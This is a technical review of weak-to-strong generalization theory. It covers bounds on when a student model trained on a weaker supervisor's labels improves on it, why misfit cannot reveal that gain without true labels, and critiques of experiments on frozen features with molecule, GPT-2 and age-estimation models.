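| Weak labels | Supervisor accuracy | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1% | 84.6% |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 88.3% |
| 1,500 | 86.4% | 88.5% |
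| 2,000 | 86.7% | 87.4% |
| 2,500 | 85.9% | 86.6% |

The gain rises and then falls, as the theory suggests, but the student's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 4 points across runs. The same pattern can also occur without feature learning. Zeinalpour and Najafi prove that, for certain ranges of supervisor noise and feature variances, linear models with fixed features can gain only when the number of weak labels is neither too small nor too large.

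### Neighboring inputs instead of features

Mixed inputs, which contain both easy and hard patterns, connect inputs that the supervisor labels well to those it doesn't. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan described a more general version of this connection, called expansion, in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024). Shin, Cooper and Sala later showed in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) that mixed inputs can produce expansion.

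Lang and colleagues assume that each input has neighbors, such as paraphrases of a sentence, and that the student usually gives neighbors the same label. Their theory doesn't specify the student's features or how the student trains.

In their main example, the task is to tell whether a film review is positive, and the supervisor is a simple rule that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise gives no label. The rule gets "an incredible waste of time" wrong but "a horrible waste of time" right. A student that treats paraphrases alike can't match both labels. Suppose the rule mislabels 10 out of 100 negative reviews, and each of the 10 has nine paraphrases of its own among the other 90. To copy one wrong label, the student would have to disagree with nine right ones, so it fits the weak labels best by calling all 100 reviews negative,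 which corrects the rule's 10 errors. This effect is called pseudolabel correction.

Coverage expansion concerns inputs without a weak label. The rule doesn't label "a dreadful waste of time", but the student gets it right because it is a paraphrase of a review that the rule labels correctly.

For a student that always treats neighbors alike and doesn't disagree too much with the weak labels, the theorem for pseudolabel correction is

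student error ≤ disagreement with weak labels + α(1 − 3c/2)

Here α is the supervisor's error. The expansion c means that if the student is right on a share u of the correctly labeled inputs, the neighbors of those inputs make up at least a share cu of the mislabeled ones. Without expansion, c is 0 and the bound reduces to the one that holds for any student. If the student is less consistent, the bound has an extra error term.

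Lang and colleagues tested this on IMDb film reviews, with a linear head on frozen features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained sentence encoder. The table covers the reviews that the rule labeled. It shows a slightly tighter bound and the student's worst error in five runs.

| True class | Rule's error | Expansion c | Bound on student error | Student error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
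| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |

The theory predicted a gain on the negative reviews but did not guarantee one on the positive reviews, where the student did slightly worse than the rule. On reviews without a weak label, the student's error rates were 16% and 29%. The bounds are approximate because the estimates of c come from a heuristic search that can miss the worst case.

The choice of student still matters, because a model that only counts words can put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", copy the rule exactly and do no better than it. Full fine-tuning is compatible with the theory as long as the finished model still treats paraphrases alike, but the theory doesn't explain why the model would do so.

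### What a pretrained starting point contributes

The student in *From Linear to Nonlinear* can start from random weights because even its hard signals are fairly easy to detect. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a harder task, in which the target is f(v\*·x) and f has no linear or quadratic trend. The supervisor uses the same f with a less accurate direction, v_weak, and the student learns its own direction, w. All three directions are unit vectors.

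Awano and Suzuki first adapt an earlier impossibility result. If w starts in a random direction and the number of examples is proportional to the dimension d, training makes no progress toward v\* as d grows, even with true labels. The random start has an alignment with v\* of about 1/√d, or 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions, and the pull toward v\* is too weak to overcome the noise. The result applies only to that amount of data. Roughly d² examples would be enough for a function whose lowest trend is cubic, according to another result they cite.

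Pretraining is represented by a principal component analysis of unlabeled inputs, which finds the direction in which they vary most. If this direction is close enough to v\*, the student starts in a region where the loss curves toward the truth. After T steps, and up to an error that vanishes as d grows, the main theorem gives

E‖w − v\*‖² ≤ a(2 − 2τ) + (1 − a)(7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²)

with a = (1 − δμ/d)^T. The region contains all directions whose alignment with v\* is at least τ, μ measures the curvature of the loss, δ sets the step size and G bounds the noise in the gradients. The last quantity, φ, bounds how much the weak labels distort the average gradient. With more training, the bound moves from the edge of the region to a floor set by the supervisor's bias and the gradient noise.

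The theorem doesn't show that training on weak labels produces a gain. If the supervisor's direction lies inside the region, the weak loss has zero gradient at that direction, because the student would fit the labels perfectly. So φ must be at least as large as the true gradient there, which is at least μ times the supervisor's distance from v\*. The floor is therefore at least twice the supervisor's squared distance, and the theorem can't guarantee that the student gets closer to v\* than the supervisor. If the supervisor's direction lies outside the region, the student was already closer to v\* before it trained on weak labels, and the theorem shows that training doesn't remove this advantage.

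The guarantee also requires a starting point very close to v\*. For three example functions, the guaranteed region extends only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees from v\*. In simulations, Yao and colleagues estimate that the usable region extends to about 50 degrees.

A student can still gain by combining what it learned in pretraining with what it learns from its supervisor. In the one-unit model, suppose the pretrained direction and the supervisor's direction each have an alignment of 0.5 with the truth, and their errors are unrelated. Training moves the student along the arc from the first direction to the second. Halfway along, its alignment with the truth rises to 0.63 because the unrelated errors partly cancel, then it falls back to 0.5 as the student reaches the supervisor's direction. In one set of simulations by Yao and colleagues, a student that started out worse than its supervisor overtook it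 at suitable step sizes.

The misfit inequality fails at the halfway point, where the supervisor's error is 3 and the student's is 2.4. The gain is 0.6, which is less than the misfit of 1.5.

### Experiments across pretraining checkpoints

Yao and colleagues also trained students from saved checkpoints of two open language models, 154 from Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B. The supervisors were the 1-billion-parameter models from the same families. The models learned to predict which of two chatbot responses was more helpful or less harmful. Each student made one pass through 4,000 weakly labeled examples.

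Students from early checkpoints did worse than their supervisors. For Pythia, this was true of about the first 15 checkpoints. Accuracy then rose above the supervisor's and leveled off, with some fluctuation. This fits the idea that pretraining is necessary, but the supervisor stayed the same throughout, so the earliest 7-billion-parameter checkpoints may simply have been weaker than their supervisors.

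For the first 50 checkpoints, the researchers compared the weakly trained student's accuracy with the accuracy of a linear probe on the checkpoint's final-layer features and with the checkpoint's ordinary evaluation loss. The table shows how much of the variation in student accuracy each measure accounts for (R²).

| Model and task | Linear probe | Evaluation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
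| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |

The probe was the better predictor in three of the four cases. But the paper describes the students as linear heads on a frozen model. If so, both accuracies come from linear heads on the same features, so a strong correlation between them is unsurprising. In that case, the experiments show that pretraining produces useful features, which the fixed-feature theories also assume, but they don't test whether weak labels change those features.

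### Strengthening one feature and keeping the rest

In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki assume less about pretraining. Their student knows a subspace of s dimensions that contains the target direction, but not the direction itself. The student is a reward model, which scores chatbot responses, and the true reward is a sum over tasks:

r\*(x) = Σₖ rₖ(θₖ·x)

The student has two layers, with a separate group of pretrained units for each task. The supervisor is a smaller network that specializes in the target task.

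The student generates its own training inputs, nearly all of which lie in the target task's subspace, so it searches s dimensions instead of d. It also caps extreme values of the supervisor's scores y, then replaces each score with y·e^y, or roughly y + y². If the reward for the target task is a fourth-degree function with no quadratic trend, its square has one, which makes the initial pull toward the target proportional to the alignment c instead of c³. With s = 128, c starts at about 0.09, so the pull is more than 100 times as strong, ignoring constants.

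After about s^1.5 steps, a constant fraction of the target units reach an alignment of at least 1 − ε with the target direction. The theorem requires ε to be at least of the same order as the supervisor's error in direction, its error in output, and the share of inputs drawn for other tasks. It therefore doesn't show that the student becomes more accurate than its supervisor on the target task. Awano and Suzuki consider the student better because it also retains the other tasks, which the supervisor never learned.

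The other features survive because an update can move a unit only along directions present in the inputs, so units with little overlap with the target subspace hardly move. A task with more units than the target is also better protected, because each unit contributes less to the output and receives a smaller update.

For contrast, Awano and Suzuki analyze ordinary fine-tuning on true labels for the target task, with inputs from all directions and no transformation of the labels. In their simulation, the direction of a second task has an alignment of 0.3 with the target direction. The second task's units therefore start out better aligned with the target than the target's own units, whose alignment is about 0.09. Since the pull is proportional to c³, the second task's units move toward the target first and lose their original feature.

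After 10,000 steps of weak training, target units with a suitable initialization reached an alignment of about 0.95, and the second task's units kept almost all of their alignment with their own direction. After 20 million steps of ordinary fine-tuning, the target units still had not converged. By then, the second task's units had reached an alignment of about 0.8 with the wrong direction.

This comparison changes the inputs and the transformation as well as the labels. The theorem also applies to true labels, which are the case where the supervisor makes no errors, so the protection doesn't come from the weak labels. The results also cover only the first layer. As Awano and Suzuki point out, training the output layer on the supervisor's scores would push the output weights for other tasks toward zero, because the scores contain no information about those tasks. The model would keep the features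 but stop using them.

### Which parts of the fixed-feature explanation survive

The four theories rely on quite different assumptions.

| Theory | Student's starting point | What the supervisor must get right | What limits the copying of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang and colleagues | Not specified | Enough neighbors of the inputs it mislabels | The student treats neighbors alike |
| Oh and colleagues | Random | Nearly all inputs with an easy signal | Enough data or early stopping |
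| Yao and colleagues | Close to the target direction | Part of the target direction | The starting point |
| Awano and Suzuki | The right subspace | Almost the whole target task | Nothing on the target task |

In most of these theories, the student can express its supervisor's errors. The ReLU student can reproduce its linear supervisor exactly by pairing each template with its negative, and the student of Yao and colleagues can do so by setting w equal to v_weak. The features still affect which errors the student picks up, by determining what it learns first. Random-feature students that stop training early work in much the same way, except that their learning speeds are fixed before training begins, whereas the speeds here change as the features change.

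Lang and colleagues' theory comes closest to the original explanation. However, their student could tell two paraphrases apart but in practice doesn't, whereas the student in the three-molecule example could not tell B and C apart.

A student whose features are learned or changed still inherits its supervisor's consistent errors, as a student with fixed features does. If the supervisor's direction is slightly wrong on every input, more weak labels won't correct the error, because the student can learn that direction as easily as the right one.

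Predictions based on feature overlap are harder to apply when the student's features can change. The initial overlap may be a poor guide to the trained student, and calculating the final overlap requires a theory of the whole training path.

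## What misfit reveals when true labels are missing

A user with no true labels can still measure the misfit, because it depends only on the supervisor's labels and the student's outputs. Burns and colleagues used a similar measure for classification, the share of test inputs on which the two models give the same answer. If either measure showed whether the student had improved, users could evaluate weak training without true labels.

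For linear heads trained by exact least squares, the gain equals the misfit if realizability holds, so a user can measure the gain without true labels. But the user can't check realizability without true labels either. If it fails, the square roots of the two models' errors still differ by at most the square root of the misfit. A large misfit also shows that at least one model has an error of at least a quarter of the misfit, but not which one.

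When Burns and colleagues added a loss term that rewards confident predictions, students agreed less with their supervisors, mainly because they copied fewer of the supervisors' mistakes. The researchers could measure the drop in agreement without true labels, but they needed true labels to find out that it came mainly from mistakes, because they had to separate the inputs the supervisor got right from those it got wrong.

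### Equal accuracy, unequal value

Li and Cai ask which supervisors a given student should learn from. As the three-molecule example showed, a supervisor's accuracy alone doesn't settle this, because the answer depends on the error that remains after the student's training rule is applied.

Suppose a student would have a squared error of 2 even with unlimited true labels, because its features miss part of the target. It can learn from either of two supervisors, whose squared errors are 8 and 2, an average of 5. If the student can express the second supervisor's error but not the first's, it removes the first's and reproduces the second's. Its error is then 2 after training on the first supervisor and 2 + 2 = 4 after training on the second. The average is 3, a gain of 2 over the supervisors. If the student can express only the first supervisor's error, the results are 8 + 2 = 10 and 2. The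 average is then 6, a gain of −1.

Knowing how the supervisors' errors correlate isn't enough to determine the student's error. Li and Cai prove that, given enough dimensions, the same set of errors and correlations is compatible with every student error from the true-label value up to that value plus the supervisor's error. For a supervisor with an error of 5 and the student above, the student's error could be anywhere from 2 to 7.

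The student inherits only the supervisor error it can express, so standard ways of combining supervisors can heavily favor the wrong one. When supervisors' errors are uncorrelated, the usual method weights each supervisor in inverse proportion to its squared error. Suppose supervisor 1 has a squared error of 100 that the student can't express and 0.01 that it can, while supervisor 2 has 0.01 that the student can't express and 1 that it can. The usual method gives supervisor 2 99% of the weight, and the student inherits an error of 0.98. Giving supervisor 1 99% of the weight would cut the inherited error to about 0.01, even though the combined labels would be far less accurate.

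In simulations with ten supervisors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors pointed in random directions. It fell to 0.34 when the share of error that the student could express varied widely among supervisors. Li and Cai do not establish which pattern real supervisors follow.

### Two worlds with the same unlabeled data

All of this depends on errors that a user can't see without true labels. To show that unlabeled data can't reveal these errors, Li and Cai construct two scenarios that differ only in their true labels.

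Each input consists of three independent coin flips, u, z and v, each equal to +1 or −1. The student can express any combination of u and z but can't use v. There are two supervisors:

g₁ = 2u + z + v

g₂ = −2u + z − v

Training removes the v term from the labels, so the students are s₁ = 2u + z and s₂ = −2u + z. Both have a misfit of 1. The target is ½u + v in the plus world and −½u − v in the minus world.

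Because the coin flips are independent, the mean squared error of any function is the sum of the squared coefficients in its difference from the target. In the plus world, supervisor 1 differs from the target by 1.5u + z, so its error is 2.25 + 1 = 3.25. Its student differs by 1.5u + z − v and has an error of 4.25. In the minus world, supervisor 1 differs by 2.5u + z + 2v, so its error is 6.25 + 1 + 4 = 11.25. Its student differs by 2.5u + z + v and has an error of 8.25.

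| World | Supervisor | Supervisor error | Student error | Misfit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plus | 1 | 3.25 | 4.25 | 1 | −1 |
| Plus | 2 | 11.25 | 8.25 | 1 | 3 |
| Minus | 1 | 11.25 | 8.25 | 1 | 3 |
| Minus | 2 | 3.25 | 4.25 | 1 | −1 |

Supervisor 1's student drops the same v from the supervisor's labels in both worlds. This adds 1 to the error in the plus world, where v was correct, but cuts the error due to v from 4 to 1 in the minus world, where v had the wrong sign.

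The inputs, the supervisors' labels and any student trained on them are identical in the two worlds. Any procedure without true labels therefore gives the same answer in both, and if that answer is that supervisor 1's student improved, it is wrong in the plus world. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the chance of error in at least one world is still 50% or more. With true labels, the student's error would be 1 in both worlds, well below either supervisor's, so the example doesn't rely on a poor student.

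Comparing supervisors with one another can't reveal an error they share. The difference between two supervisors' labels equals the difference between their errors, so a shared error cancels out.

A user therefore needs to assume something about the target. If the targets were ½u and −½u, which the student can express, the gain would be 1 for both supervisors in both worlds, equal to the misfit. Approximate realizability is also enough, up to the earlier limit of a quarter of the misfit. The target here exceeds that limit, which is 0.25, because the part the student cannot express has a mean square of 1.

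For students that shrink their labels, as in ridge regression or early stopping, realizability isn't enough to infer a gain from misfit. In the earlier example of a student that halves its labels, a supervisor's output of 2 gives a misfit of 1 whatever the truth is, but the gain is 1 if the truth is 1 and −1 if the truth is 2.

Lang and colleagues propose an alternative for classification, the expansion condition, and show how to check it on finite data. The check needs true labels for at least a sample, because expansion concerns the neighbors of inputs that the supervisor mislabels. Their guarantee weakens as disagreement with the weak labels grows, which is the opposite of the misfit inequality. Charikar and colleagues regard raising the misfit as a general way to encourage gains, though they accept that the kind of disagreement might matter outside their setting.

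### Whether training helped and which supervisor to use

These two decisions require different facts about the target. Expanding the squares gives

gain = ‖g‖² − ‖s‖² − 2E[f(g − s)]

error of s₁ − error of s₂ = ‖s₁‖² − ‖s₂‖² − 2E[f(s₁ − s₂)]

A user can compute everything except the last term in each line. The gain depends on how the target relates to g − s, the part of the labels that the student failed to fit. The choice between supervisors depends on how the target relates to s₁ − s₂, the difference between the two students. For a least-squares student, g − s is orthogonal to the student's subspace, which contains s₁ − s₂, so learning one unknown term gives no information about the other.

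In the two worlds, the gain depends on the target's v coefficient. Realizability fixes that coefficient at zero and so determines the gain. It doesn't determine which supervisor is better, because that depends on the target's u coefficient. Supervisor 1 is better if the target is ½u and worse if it is −½u.

A user can also mix the supervisors' labels. The best mix gives supervisor 1 a weight of 5/8 in the plus world and 3/8 in the minus world. Each mix yields a student error of 2 in its own world. Equal weights yield 2.25 in both worlds, and no method without true labels can guarantee a lower error.

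Here too, the supervisor with the larger gain produces the worse student, so the gain is a poor basis for choosing a supervisor. Li and Cai prove that for least-squares students, maximizing the gain over all weighted averages of supervisors always puts all the weight on one supervisor, however useful mixing would be.

### When the supervisors' training rules are known

Supervisors usually learned from the target, so their labels contain information about it. If a user knows exactly how each supervisor's labels depend on the target, for example that they are the best least-squares fit on known features, the labels reveal the part of the target that those features can represent. The part that no supervisor's features can represent stays unknown.

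A student trained on these labels may still produce outputs with a component in the unseen part, because its features combine seen and unseen directions. Li and Cai call this component leakage. For least-squares and ridge supervisors, if nothing else limits the target, the unlabeled data determine every gain if and only if no student has leakage. The data determine the best choice of supervisors if and only if all the students have the same leakage, because equal leakage cancels in comparisons.

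For instance, let a, b and c be unrelated features with mean square 1, and let the target be a + b + kc, with k unknown. Supervisor 1 has features a and b, so its labels are a + b. Supervisor 2 has only a, so its labels are a. The student has two features, b and the sum a + c. It learns b + (a + c)/2 from Supervisor 1 and (a + c)/2 from Supervisor 2, with a leakage of c/2 in both cases. Supervisor 1's student has the lower error by exactly 1 whatever k is, so we can choose it without knowing k. But we can't tell whether it improves on Supervisor 1, because its gain is k − ½, which could be positive or negative.

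If the leakages differ, the choice between supervisors is uncertain too. Suppose supervisor 1 has only feature a, supervisor 2 has only b, and the student's single feature is a − b + 2c. The target is either a + b + 2c or a + b − 2c. Supervisor 1's student has an error of 4.83 for the first target and 7.5 for the second, while these errors are swapped for supervisor 2's student. Knowing each supervisor's accuracy would not help the user choose, because both supervisors have an error of 5 for either target.

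There is no leakage if the supervisors' features together cover all of the student's. This condition excludes students with features that all their supervisors lack, but such features are much of the reason for using a strong student. The rules must also hold exactly, whereas a supervisor trained on limited data follows them only approximately. Nobody has such equations for language models.

A weaker assumption treats each supervisor's labels as a multiple of the target plus an error. If each supervisor's error is unrelated to the outputs of students trained on the *other* supervisors, three or more supervisors are generally enough to reduce the choice to one unknown number, though the gains remain undetermined. The usual assumption, that supervisors' errors are unrelated to each other and to the target, doesn't guarantee this reduction, because training can create correlations between the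 parts of the errors that remain.

### How many true labels close the gap

Each unknown term is an average of the target multiplied by a known function, so a user can estimate both from a random sample of true labels. In the two-worlds example, a single noise-free label identifies the true target, because the two possible targets have opposite signs on every input.

In general, the number of labels needed to determine the sign of a gain grows with the inverse square of its size, so a gain half as large needs four times as many labels. The number grows slowly as more supervisors are checked at once. In simulations with gains of size 0.25, Li and Cai measured how many labels gave a 90% chance of getting every sign right. When the parts that the students failed to fit were unrelated to one another, the number rose from 175 for 2 supervisors to 749 for 256. When those parts were all the same,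 it stayed between about 100 and 110.

How hard it is to choose the weights depends on what Li and Cai call the unresolved trace, d. This is the number of independent directions in which the candidate students' predictions differ, with each direction counted only by the fraction of it that lies in the unseen part of the target. If the training rules are unknown, every direction counts in full, and d is at most the number of supervisors minus one. In the example with equal leakages, d is 0. In the example with opposite leakages, the students differ in one direction, two-thirds of which is unseen, so d is 2/3.

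With n true labels, the expected excess error over the best weights is at most v²d/n, where v² bounds the mean square of the part of a label that the user can't already predict, including noise. With five supervisors, v² = 1 and 400 labels, the excess is at most 0.01, even if the student has thousands of features. No method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

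Randomly chosen labels can still miss the only inputs on which the candidate students differ. If those inputs make up one case in a thousand, a random sample of 100 will include none of them about 90% of the time.

The true labels might also be more useful for training the student directly. Suppose the student has 50 features that can express the target, the label noise has variance 1, and the best mix of nine supervisors has an error of 0.1. By the formulas for Gaussian features, using 100 true labels to choose the mix's weights gives an error of about 0.20, while least-squares training on those labels alone gives 1.02. With 1,000 labels, the errors are 0.11 and 0.05. With a better training method, direct training can give the lower error with far fewer labels. In one simulation where the target depended mostly on a few features, well-tuned ridge regression on true labels alone did better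 than the mix after a few dozen labels.

### Which students the results cover

The formulas require squared loss and the same linear training rule for all supervisors. A training rule is linear if training on a mixture of label sets gives the same mixture of the students trained on each set. This holds for linear heads on frozen features, including ridge regression with a fixed penalty and gradient descent from zero with a fixed stopping time. It fails if the user retunes the penalty or stopping time for each set of labels, as people normally do. Full fine-tuning qualifies only if the network stays close to its linear approximation.

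Li and Cai don't settle the question for other losses. Mulgund and Pabbaraju's theorem covers KL divergence, but it also assumes realizability, so it doesn't solve the user's problem. The basic obstacle is the same for any loss or type of network. Once the supervisor's labels are fixed, changing the true answers doesn't change those labels or any student trained on them, so the misfit stays the same even though the gain can change sign.

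## Tests on frozen representations

Researchers who test these theories have the true labels that a user would lack, so they can measure the gain directly. In three papers, they froze both models' features and trained only the heads. Charikar and colleagues did this first, in 2024, followed in 2025 by Mulgund and Pabbaraju and by Dong and colleagues. All the models are small by current standards.

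### Simulated networks

Charikar and colleagues first used synthetic tasks. A random five-layer network turned eight inputs into 16 features, and each task was a random linear head on those features. The supervisor was a two-layer network and the student an eight-layer one. Both learned their features from 10 tasks with 2,000 examples each. The researchers then froze the features and drew 100 new tasks. For each task, they trained the supervisor's head on 2,000 true labels and the student's head on 2,000 labels from the supervisor.

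Gain and misfit were almost equal across the 100 tasks. They were also almost equal when the student had the target's own features, but this was close to guaranteed because the target is then realizable and linear heads form a subspace. Only errors in training and sampling could make the two numbers differ in that case.

Pretrained features are a better test because they can miss part of the target. For linear heads and unlimited data, the identity for linear subspaces gives

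misfit − gain = 2E[(f outside)(g outside)]

where "outside" again marks the part that the student can't express. The near-equality in the simulation suggests that the supervisor had learned little of what the student's features missed.

The match also held when the researchers passed each head's output through a tanh, ReLU or sigmoid, which makes the class of functions non-convex. The features stayed frozen, so the test is still far from full fine-tuning.

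They then cut the pretraining data to 5 tasks with 250 examples each, while keeping 2,000 labels for each head. The eight-layer student now had the worse features, and its misfit roughly equaled the accuracy it lost relative to its supervisor. The formula explains the change of sign, because if the supervisor is nearly perfect, g outside is nearly the same as f outside, so the misfit is about ‖f outside‖² and the gain is about −‖f outside‖². Anyone who assumed the deeper network was stronger would have read the misfit as an improvement of the same size.

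### Molecules

For real tasks, Charikar and colleagues used MolBERT, a transformer with 12 layers and 768 features pretrained on molecules, as the student. The supervisors were eight transformers with two layers and 8 to 96 features, pretrained for 2 epochs instead of 100. The models predicted solubility (the ESOL dataset), the energy change when a molecule dissolves in water (FreeSolv) and lipophilicity, a molecule's affinity for fats (Lipop).

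In plots, the gain rose with the misfit on all three datasets, and Charikar and colleagues concluded that the misfit characterizes the gain accurately. Their tables are less favorable. Theorem 1 says that the student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit. These are the results for Lipop, averaged over three splits of the data:

| Supervisor's features | Supervisor error minus misfit | Student error | Excess over the limit |
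|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.897 | 1.071 | 0.174 |
| 48 | 0.973 | 1.129 | 0.156 |
| 24 | 1.033 | 1.120 | 0.087 |
| 64 | 1.062 | 1.144 | 0.082 |
| 32 | 1.062 | 1.130 | 0.068 |
| 16 | 1.146 | 1.195 | 0.049 |
| 12 | 1.150 | 1.187 | 0.037 |
| 8 | 1.196 | 1.240 | 0.044 |

The student's error is above the limit in every row. It is also above the limit for every supervisor on ESOL, by up to 3.4, and on FreeSolv, by up to 6.5. This excess equals the misfit minus the gain, so the misfit overstated the gain in all 24 cases.

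This doesn't refute the theory, because Theorem 2 allows for correction terms. But those terms have unspecified constants, so almost no result could contradict it. The tests do show that the corrections are too large to ignore on these datasets.

One likely reason is that MolBERT's features miss part of each target. On Lipop, the excess is largest for two of the wider supervisors, which may have learned more of what the student can't express. The other likely reason is a shortage of data. FreeSolv contains only about 640 molecules, fewer than the student's 768 features, so a linear head can fit almost any set of training labels exactly, which is far from the ideal projection over the whole population.

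Charikar and colleagues also tested BERT models that scored student essays and French models that rated reviews of public services. They report that the plots largely followed the same trend.

### Choosing a supervisor by the bound

When several supervisors are available, Theorem 1 suggests training a student on each one's labels, subtracting each student's misfit from its supervisor's error, and keeping the student with the smallest difference.

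On Lipop, this rule finds the best student but swaps three neighboring pairs, all with differences small enough to be noise. On ESOL, it also finds the best student, but it ranks the supervisor with 24 features last, although that supervisor's student is fourth of eight. On FreeSolv, it picks the fourth-best student, whose error is 30% higher than the best one's.

An even simpler rule is to prefer the supervisor with the most features. The table gives each rule's rank correlation with the students' true order, calculated from the published averages.

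| Dataset | Error of best student | Error of student chosen by the bound | Error of student with the widest supervisor | Rank correlation, bound | Rank correlation, width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipop | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| ESOL | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| FreeSolv | 3.84 | 5.00 | 4.78 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

These differences are uncertain because there are only eight supervisors and three splits, but there is no sign that the misfit adds much information beyond the supervisors' sizes.

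A more basic problem is that the rule requires the supervisor's true error, which takes true labels to measure. Someone with those labels could measure each student's error directly and wouldn't need the bound.

### GPT-2 and image classifiers

Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested the classification version of the theorem. As the theorem requires, each student was a weighted average of k = 100 logistic heads, trained with reverse KL. In simulations like those of Charikar and colleagues, gain and misfit again nearly matched, though the results were noisier with 100 classes than with 2.

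For text, the smallest GPT-2 model supervised the medium, large and XL versions. The text datasets were BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), SciQ (science questions), CosmosQA (reading comprehension that requires common sense) and Amazon Polarity (product reviews). The supervisor's head learned from true labels on half of the training data, and the students learned from its predictions on the other half. For images, AlexNet, an early image classifier, supervised the stronger ResNet-50 and ViT-B/8 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

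Every text student had a lower test loss than its supervisor. On all six datasets, the stronger the student, the larger its misfit and the lower its loss. Accuracy improved or held steady on both image datasets and on every text dataset except BoolQ.

The larger GPT-2 models have more features, yet they fitted the weak labels less closely. If they had the smaller models' features plus some extra ones, they should have fitted the labels at least as well, apart from the effects of regularization and imperfect training. So the result supports the idea that larger pretrained models have different features, not just more of them.

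Still, there are only three students per text dataset and two per image dataset. The students on each dataset share a supervisor, so a larger gain just means a lower student loss. Anything that changes steadily with model size would show a similar relationship. The researchers trained each student 10 times but each supervisor only once, so the error bars leave out variation between supervisors.

ViT-B/8 was more accurate on ImageNet with multiple heads trained on reverse KL than Burns and colleagues found with the same supervisor and a single head trained on ordinary cross-entropy. This doesn't establish that reverse KL is better, because the number of heads also changed.

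### Replacing the target

In the text and image tests, the misfit was consistently larger than the gain. Some of the difference came from using too few heads. When Mulgund and Pabbaraju compared k = 1, 10, 50 and 100 heads, the difference shrank as k rose and then leveled off. ImageNet was the exception, which they attribute to its 1,000 classes. The theorem's error term is proportional to √(c/k) for c classes. At k = 100, √(c/k) is 0.14 for two classes and 3.2 for ImageNet.

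They attributed much of the remaining difference to a failure of the realizability assumption, since even students trained on true labels had a substantial test loss. When they evaluated against the best such student's predictions instead of the true labels, gain and misfit matched more closely, as described in the section on squared loss.

For linear heads and squared loss, a replacement like this guarantees that misfit equals gain for any supervisor, because the new target lies within the student's reach and f outside is zero. For averages of logistic heads, the theorem similarly guarantees the inequality, up to its error terms. The result therefore confirms that training 100 heads on the available data brought the students close to the ideal one, even though the training problem is non-convex and the theorem's own constants are far too large to guarantee this. But the result isn't evidence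 that the misfit measures improvement on the real task.

The check also assumes that the student trained on true labels found the best function its features allow. If that student overfitted, the check treats its mistakes as correct. A student with the same features but trained on weak labels may share some of those mistakes and get credit for them.

### Estimating age from photographs

Dong and colleagues tested a different prediction, that students gain by filtering out noise in directions where their features don't overlap with the supervisor's. Their formulas worked in simulations, where they could set the overlap, but with real models they had to estimate it.

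The main task on real data was to estimate people's ages from photographs in the UTKFace dataset, with 20,000 images for training and 3,708 for testing. The student was CLIP ViT-B/32, a model pretrained on images and captions, and the supervisors were five ResNets of increasing depth. All the heads were linear, with a tiny ridge penalty.

To vary the noise, the researchers added random errors to the ages in the training data. The PGR rose as the errors grew. It also rose in a second test, where the models classified colored handwritten digits and the researchers flipped some of the labels at random. The theory predicts this, but added noise also makes the supervisor worse, so a higher PGR doesn't mean a better student.

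Two predictions about the amount of data also held. The PGR fell as the supervisor received more true labels, and additional weak labels had diminishing returns. The students' errors still kept falling with more labels of either kind. But with enough true labels, training the student directly on them could work better than training it on weak labels.

### An overlap estimate that can't detect overlap

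Dong and colleagues also report that the PGR was higher when the overlap was a smaller share of the supervisor's intrinsic dimension. This result would be the most distinctive evidence for their theory, but their estimate doesn't measure overlap.

They first found each model's intrinsic dimension, the number of directions needed to account for 99% of the variance in its features. It was 443 for CLIP. They then compared directions between models. CLIP has 768 features and the ResNets have 512 or 2,048, so they multiplied one model's directions by a random orthogonal matrix to match the sizes.

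Such a matrix approximately preserves the relationships among one model's features, but it destroys any relationship between the two models' features. After the random rotation, a supervisor direction is equally likely to point anywhere, so on average the same fraction of it falls in the student's subspace, whatever the models have in common. With intrinsic dimensions d_s and d_w, the expected estimate is

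d_s × d_w / D

If the matrix preserves lengths, D is the larger of the two feature counts. The published UTKFace values instead match dividing by the smaller count, which would follow if the matrix were scaled differently. In both cases, the estimate depends only on the dimensions.

| Supervisor | Features | Intrinsic dimension | Published overlap | 443 × intrinsic dimension / smaller feature count | Published overlap / intrinsic dimension |
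|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 194 | 167.6 | 167.9 | 0.86 |
| ResNet-34 | 512 | 150 | 130.0 | 129.8 | 0.87 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 522 | 301.1 | 301.1 | 0.58 |
| ResNet-101 | 2,048 | 615 | 354.5 | 354.7 | 0.58 |
| ResNet-152 | 2,048 | 589 | 339.9 | 339.7 | 0.58 |

Comparing CLIP with itself shows the problem. The true overlap is 443, but this method would give about 443²/768, or 256.

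The values in the last column are 0.86 and 0.87 for the two smaller ResNets and 0.58 for all three larger ones. The same two groups also differ in intrinsic dimension, with one group below the student and the other above it. Dong and colleagues list the effects of overlap and of intrinsic dimension as separate findings, but both come from a single contrast between small and large ResNets, which also differ in many other ways.

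The test on colored digits was meant to isolate the effect of overlap by using supervisors with similar intrinsic dimensions, between 117 and 128. The published overlaps again fall into two groups, at about 5% of the supervisor's intrinsic dimension for supervisors with 512 features and 1.5% for those with 2,048. The overlaps roughly equal the product of the student's and supervisor's intrinsic dimensions divided by the larger feature count. For the first supervisor and a student of intrinsic dimension 28, this formula gives 28 × 117/512 = 6.4, and the published value is 6.2.

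These image tests therefore provide no evidence about whether overlap matters in real models. This doesn't undermine the variance formulas or the simulations, where the overlap was real.

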